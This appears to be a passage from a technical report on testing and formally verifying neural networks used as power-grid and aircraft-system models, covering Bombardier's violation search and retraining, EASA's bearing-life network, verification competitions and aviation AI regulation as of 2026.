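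Operators can also use a prediction as the starting point for a solver, which then enforces the limits. Bhan and colleagues report that this cut the number of solver steps on a Texas grid by a factor of about 7.5. Kemabonta and colleagues found a statistically insignificant speedup of 1.12 on their grid. But even starting from the exact solution gave a speedup of only 1.17, so their solver settings probably left little to gain from any prediction.

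### What the proof leaves out

A proof applies to the grid model, which may be wrong. In the example with one unit, the worst overload is 8 MW for a line limit of 100 MW. If hot weather lowers the real limit to 90 MW, the worst overload becomes 18 MW. The DC approximation also ignores reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work but still uses line capacity. A line that carries 100 MW of active power and 30 Mvar of reactive power has a total load of √(100² + 30²) = 104.4 MVA. A neural network's output could therefore pass the DC check and still load the line 4.4% above its limit.

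Venzke and colleagues also assume that no line is out of service. If one fails, power takes different routes and the proof no longer applies. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) present a verifier that can treat both line and bus data as uncertain. They demonstrate power-flow verification on a 24-bus grid.

The guarantee also does not cover demands outside the stated region. The 2020 study excluded loads above 100% because the grid often could not meet them without cutting off customers, but an operator might most want a quick answer in such an emergency.

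Rounding can also invalidate a proof, because verifiers often assume exact arithmetic while computers round every result. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradicted the guarantees of a supposedly complete verifier. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that change their behaviour when they detect a particular order or precision in a computer's calculations. Every verifier tested gave wrong results for these networks.

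Rounding errors are usually tiny in a network that nobody has designed to deceive, but a grid can amplify them. Giraud and colleagues describe a short line that turns a voltage error into a current error 5,000 times as large. At ordinary 32-bit precision, one rounding error in a voltage would shift that line's power by about 0.03 MW, which a small safety margin would cover. Compressing the weights to 8 bits causes much larger errors. NNV3 can include rounded weights in a proof but does not yet model the fixed-point arithmetic that compressed networks may use.

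## Searching for violations in aircraft system models and proving their absence

Engineers can search for inputs at which a network breaks a physical rule, or try to prove that no such input exists. In a 2022 study with the aircraft maker Bombardier, a search found thousands of violations in two learned models of aircraft systems. Retraining removed 78% to 100% of them, but in one case it also doubled the model's typical error. Retraining also could not rule out violations that the search had missed. Formal verification can rule out such violations, but for an aviation network that estimates the remaining life of bearings, developers have proved properties only near individual test points.

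### Learned models before the first flight

Aircraft engineers use models to check whether a system will meet its requirements and to prepare flight tests. In *Physics-Guided Adversarial Machine Learning for Aircraft Systems Simulation*, Ben Braiek, Reid and Khomh (2022) explain that such a model must reproduce the system's behaviour in every condition the system may meet, because problems that first appear in production or in flight are expensive to fix. Building a physics-based model takes detailed knowledge of the system and a lot of calibration, whereas a neural network can learn from measurements. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) report that industry routinely uses neural networks in place of engineering simulations during design and testing. They examined one that predicts the stress in an aircraft part.

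Ben Braiek and colleagues studied two networks trained on flight-test data. One predicts the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) from the aircraft's airspeed, weight, and slat and flap positions. Slats and flaps are surfaces that extend at low speed to add lift. The other network predicts the skin temperature at two places on the wing's front edge, which hot air heats from inside to prevent ice.

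Flight-test data are scarce because conditions must stay steady during each measurement. For the anti-icing system, a pilot may have to fly for tens of minutes to obtain one usable point. The team had 1,338 points for the angle of attack and only 90 for the anti-icing system. US certification rules require equipment to work "under all foreseeable operating conditions", and 90 points cannot cover all of those conditions.

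Bombardier's engineers therefore added artificial examples whose answers follow from physics. If no hot air flows, the skin must be as cold as the air outside. If the aircraft stands still, they set the skin temperature equal to that of the hot air, which is a simplification because still air also carries some heat away. During training, a program altered each real example in one of these ways half the time.

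### Expected responses as test rules

In steady level flight, lift equals weight. At ordinary angles of attack, lift grows in proportion to the angle and to the square of the airspeed, so

W = k V² (α − α₀)

Here W is the weight, V the airspeed, α the angle of attack, α₀ the angle at which the wing produces no lift, and k a constant that depends on the wing. If α is 6° above α₀, flying 10% faster lowers α by about 1.0°, and carrying 10% more weight raises it by 0.6°. Extending the flaps lowers α₀, so the aircraft needs a smaller angle of attack for the same lift.

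The test rules keep only the directions of these effects. One rule requires the predicted angle to rise when the aircraft gets slower or heavier or retracts its slats or flaps, and another requires it to fall when these inputs change in the opposite direction. A third requires the prediction to stay nearly constant when the inputs change by no more than the measurement error. For the anti-icing system, for example, the predicted skin temperature must rise when the hot air has a higher pressure or temperature, and fall when the aircraft flies faster.

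A test compares a real flight point x with an altered point x̂. If the output should rise, the deviation is

d = f(x) − f(x̂)

and the network breaks the rule if d exceeds a tolerance that the engineers set. Early versions of the method had no tolerance and reported a large number of tiny deviations that could have come from sensor noise. The altered point may lie anywhere between the real value and the end of an input's range. A slow drift in the wrong direction can therefore add up to a violation, whereas the small fixed steps used to test the fire-resistance models would miss it.

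The altered point must also be a condition the aircraft could encounter. The team excluded combinations of altitude, airspeed and temperature outside the flight envelope, and speeds too high for extended slats and flaps. Only 31% of randomly altered points for the angle-of-attack model passed this filter.

The search can find only errors that the rules cover. The engineers wrote no rule for how slats and flaps affect skin temperature, because the direction of the effect depends on where the sensor is. They also warned that simple rules may fail in more complicated systems when several inputs change a lot at once.

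### Searching with a swarm

Ben Braiek and colleagues compared random sampling with two search algorithms. In particle swarm optimisation, each "particle" is a candidate input that moves through the permitted region. Its velocity v and position x change at every step:

v ← 0.8v + 0.65r₁(p − x) + 0.75r₂(g − x), then x ← x + v

Here p is the input with the largest deviation this particle has found so far, g is the input with the largest deviation any particle has found, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The particles thus move towards the worst known violations while still exploring. The other method, a genetic algorithm, combines and randomly alters the inputs with the largest deviations.

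| Search, 903,000 generated inputs | Violations, angle of attack | Violations, anti-icing |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 3,186 | 67 |
| Genetic algorithm | 2,161 | 56 |
| Particle swarm | 25,134 | 3,885 |

The swarm found about 8 times as many violations as random sampling in one model and 58 times as many in the other. For the anti-icing model, only about one valid random input in 12,000 broke a rule, so a random test of 1,000 inputs would have a 92% chance of finding no violations. The genetic algorithm did worse than random sampling, partly because it produced fewer valid inputs.

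The number of violations the swarm finds does not measure how common they are, because the particles gather where they have already found some. In the anti-icing model, 82% of the violations the swarm generated were exact duplicates, which the team discarded. Many of the rest may be nearby points that expose the same fault.

The anti-icing network often failed the test for small measurement errors, probably because it had so few training examples. It also broke more of the rules that require the predicted skin temperature to fall than of those that require it to rise. A falling temperature leads to cold skins, which are rare in the flight data because the system keeps the skin warm. Overestimating the temperature is also most dangerous when the skin is cold, because ice can form on a wing at −5 °C that the model puts at +2 °C.

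Two Bombardier engineers who reviewed the method saw it as a way to automate their usual "what if" questions about a model, such as what happens when one input rises by 1%.

### Retraining on the violations

A violation gives no correct value to train on, because nobody has flown the altered condition. It gives only the direction in which the prediction should have moved. The team therefore continued training with a penalty for each violation found:

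P = (max(τ, d) − τ)²

where τ is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.2°, a prediction that falls by 0.5° when it should rise costs 0.3² = 0.09, and one that falls by 0.1° costs nothing. This is a soft constraint like the slope penalty for fire resistance, but it acts at inputs where the network has already failed instead of at the training points.

For each batch of examples, a program multiplies the penalty by a power of ten that brings it close to the network's original data loss. If that loss was 0.01, a penalty of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.01 and adds 0.005 to the total. If training reduces the penalty to 0.0005, the weight rises to 10 and the penalty again adds 0.005. The pressure to remove violations therefore does not weaken as they shrink, which may be one reason accuracy sometimes suffered. After the engineers asked for control over this trade-off, the team added another multiplier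 with a minimum of 1, which lets engineers favour consistency more strongly but not accuracy.

To measure the effect, the team retrained the networks on violations near the training flights, then retested violations near flights held back from training. Before retraining, the root-mean-square error was 0.498° for the angle of attack, and 4.1 °C and 7.5 °C for the two skin temperatures.

| Model and search | Violations before | Still violations after | Error after |
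|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack, random | 5,267 | 1,012 | 0.497° |
| Angle of attack, genetic | 2,850 | 636 | 0.444° |
| Angle of attack, swarm | 39,551 | 5,747 | 0.996° |
| Anti-icing, random | 509 | 0 | 4.7 °C and 7.9 °C |
| Anti-icing, genetic | 459 | 4 | 4.0 °C and 7.2 °C |
| Anti-icing, swarm | 20,545 | 18 | 4.4 °C and 6.8 °C |

Retraining the angle-of-attack model on the violations found by the swarm removed 85% of them but doubled the model's error. The 5,747 that remained outnumber all the violations random sampling found in the original network. Retraining on the genetic algorithm's much smaller set reduced the error by 11% and the number of violations by 78%. These percentages don't show which retrained version is more consistent, because each was retested only on the violations from its own search.

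Bombardier's engineers argued that a model with an error of 1° that responds correctly can be more useful than one with an error of 0.5° that does not. This is reasonable if the model is used to find out how a change of weight affects the aircraft. But a 1° error matters to someone who needs the angle itself, because it is as large as the effect of flying 10% faster in the example above.

### Why the repaired network has no guarantee

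Because the retested violations came from held-out flights, the improvement must reflect more than memorised corrections. But the retest covers only inputs on which the original network failed. Retraining changes weights that affect predictions everywhere, so it can create violations at inputs that previously had none.

Suppose a network predicts skin temperatures of 20, 24, 22 and 25 °C at four increasing hot-air pressures. A search finds the drop from 24 to 22, and retraining raises the third prediction to 26. This removes the original violation but creates a new one, because the prediction now drops from 26 to 25 at the fourth pressure. The network would pass a retest of the original violation, so finding the new one requires another search.

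If a new random search of 814,000 valid inputs, about as many as the anti-icing test used, found no violation, the rule of 3/n would put the violation rate below one in 270,000. This bound would hold only for independent inputs drawn in the same way, and the inputs in the anti-icing test cluster around 90 flights. A swarm search is better at finding violations, but its inputs depend on one another, so one that finds no violations does not support even this bound.

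A proof would have to cover every pair of inputs that a rule compares. To do this, an engineer can give x to one copy of the network and x̂ to another, then calculate the largest possible deviation d with the exact method described for power grids. If that maximum is within the tolerance, the region contains no violations.

The angle-of-attack network has 224 ReLU units, so two copies have 448, about three times as many as the grid networks that Venzke and colleagues checked on a laptop. A solver may or may not finish, but the size doesn't rule it out. Until recently, the standard file format for such problems could not express a comparison between two runs of the same network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a new version, released in 2026, can.

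Testing the whole input region at high resolution is also an option for a network with so few inputs, and a simpler one. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a presentation from the aircraft-systems supplier Collins Aerospace, lists it as a possibility for simple systems. A grid of 250 airspeeds, 400 weights and five combinations of slats and flaps has 500,000 points, about half as many as the search generated, and would miss only violations between neighbouring points. But the anti-icing model has six continuous inputs, so even 20 values of each would make 64 million points for every slat and flap setting.

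### A network that estimates the life of a bearing

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, and Collins Aerospace studied whether formal verification could help to approve neural networks, and published the results in April 2023 as *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*. Their example was a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment. According to EASA, maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so an error does not directly affect an aircraft in flight. It can still be unsafe if it leads them to keep a worn bearing in place.

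The network predicts a bearing's life from condition indicators, which are quantities calculated from sensor data that track wear. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) presents the network as a test problem with two main properties, stability and monotonicity. Stability requires that small changes in the indicators cause only small changes in the predicted life. Monotonicity, the more physical property, requires that if an indicator rises as a bearing wears, a higher reading must not lead to a longer predicted life.

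Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, gives a precise form of stability for surrogate models. Around a known input X, engineers choose a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each output. The property holds if

max(fᵢ(Z) − uᵢ(X), lᵢ(X) − fᵢ(Z)) ≤ 0

for every output i and every input Z within 5% of X. The same presentation lists monotonicity in some of the inputs as a further requirement for surrogates.

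A stable network can still break a physical law. Suppose the stability test allows the estimate of remaining life to change by up to 20 hours when the readings change by 5%. A network that adds 3 hours whenever the wear indicator rises by 5% passes this test, but it fails the monotonicity test because more wear should never increase the estimate.

#### Properties near the test points

Ideally, both properties would hold for every possible set of readings. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) replaced each global property with a set of local ones, each stated around one point of the test data, to make the problem manageable for existing tools. The competition version, described in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), has three convolutional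 networks that differ in input size and number of filters. Its monotonicity tests shift the readings in one direction by 5% to 20%.

Local proofs leave most of the input region unchecked. If a proof covers a tenth of the range of each of ten inputs, it covers one ten-billionth of the region, and 1,000 such proofs cover at most one ten-millionth. But real readings occupy only a small part of the region, because indicators of the same wear tend to rise together, so the proofs may cover a much larger share of the readings a real bearing would produce. Kirov and colleagues leave it to future work to establish how well the local properties represent the global ones.

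#### Proofs, counterexamples and timeouts

Kirov and colleagues check each local property in two steps. They first use abstract interpretation, which calculates with ranges, much like the residual proofs for flow models. The resulting range is usually too wide, but if it satisfies the property, the property is proved. Otherwise, a program simulates many specific inputs to look for a real violation.

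Suppose the network predicts 400 hours and the property allows this prediction to change by at most 20 hours. If the calculated range is 385 to 415 hours, this proves the property. If the range is 370 to 425 hours, the result is inconclusive, because the method may have overestimated the range. If a simulated input then gives 423 hours, that counterexample disproves the property. If all the simulated inputs give between 388 and 412 hours, the question remains open. A timeout also leaves the question open, so it does not count as a pass.

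Kirov and colleagues conclude that their numerical results confirm the approach is applicable. EASA's summary of ForMuLA is more reserved. It states that the project produced concrete evidence of how formal and statistical methods can help check data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but it gives no success rates, recommends no particular tool, and calls for further work before the tools can handle large networks. Cofer names α,β-CROWN, NNV, Marabou and VeriNet as candidate tools.

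The competition still included the bearing networks in 2026, when α,β-CROWN placed first among 13 tools. Tools gained 10 points for each proof or valid counterexample, received none for a timeout, and lost 150 for each wrong answer.

Counterexamples must also be checked. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the stated input region, to allow for rounding. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then prove a property while another disproved it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must lie strictly within the region. If the output breaks the property only when the organisers allow an error of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

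A valid counterexample may not matter to an engineer. The test might have shifted the readings in ways that wear would not, creating a pattern that no bearing produces. The violation might also be too small to affect maintenance, or the rule itself might be wrong. Other counterexamples reveal real faults. Cofer describes using Marabou to check a collision-avoidance network. The check confirmed that the aircraft always turns away when another one flying in the same direction is less than 2,750 metres from it. It also showed that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance considered, which nobody had intended.

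Engineers can retrain a network on counterexamples from a verifier, just as Ben Braiek and colleagues retrained on counterexamples from a search. Retraining changes the weights, so any earlier proof no longer applies. If engineers repeat the verification after each round of retraining until it succeeds, the last proof, not the retraining, guarantees that the final network satisfies the verified property.

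### The rules in late 2026

EASA has published guidance on neural networks but no binding technical requirements for them yet. Its main guidance, the Concept Paper, describes "learning assurance", the evidence developers should collect about a network's data, training and behaviour. The second issue appeared in March 2024. EASA released a proposed third issue in June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

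The binding rules are still proposals. EASA published the first set in November 2025, partly to bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not responded to them in September. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, describes a planned second proposal that would apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation.

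An industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee in 2019 to produce a standard for aircraft systems and equipment that use machine learning. It is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025, and SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In its June 2026 annual report, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development. The committee plans to complete a supporting document in June 2027, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

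#### Whether physical consistency is required

Two descriptions of these rules name properties that a model should have, but neither mentions physical consistency. In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) asks how developers have verified that a model performs its intended function and has "generalisation and robustness properties". Cofer's 2023 outline of the joint standard lists generalisation, stability and robustness. In that outline, generalisation concerns new inputs between the training points, stability concerns small changes around those points, and robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the permitted region.

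A developer can still make a physical property binding by writing it into the requirements for a particular system. If the intended function of a bearing-life estimator includes never predicting a longer life for a more worn bearing, the developer has to verify that property. EASA also asks whether the evidence covers abnormal and extreme conditions, and the results of a search like Bombardier's would help show whether it does.

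Formal proof appears to be one of several accepted kinds of evidence. Cofer suggests that developers of simple networks in critical systems could justify the absence of unintended behaviour with formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data. He expects that this cannot yet be done for complex networks, such as those that process images. For the least critical functions, he proposes testing the software as a black box.

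#### Models that stay on the ground

The angle-of-attack and anti-icing models are engineering tools that are not installed on aircraft, so rules for onboard equipment would not cover them directly. EASA proposes a separate principle for AI tools used by approved organisations. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need approval. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

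Under this principle, a model that only suggests a design would probably need no qualification if engineers then test every relevant property of that design. This reasoning does not apply when a model chooses what to test. To certify icing protection, engineers analyse the most critical flight conditions instead of flying all of them. If they selected these conditions with a network that wrongly predicts a warm wing in some cold, fast condition, they would leave that condition out. The tests they did fly could then all match the network's predictions without revealing the error.
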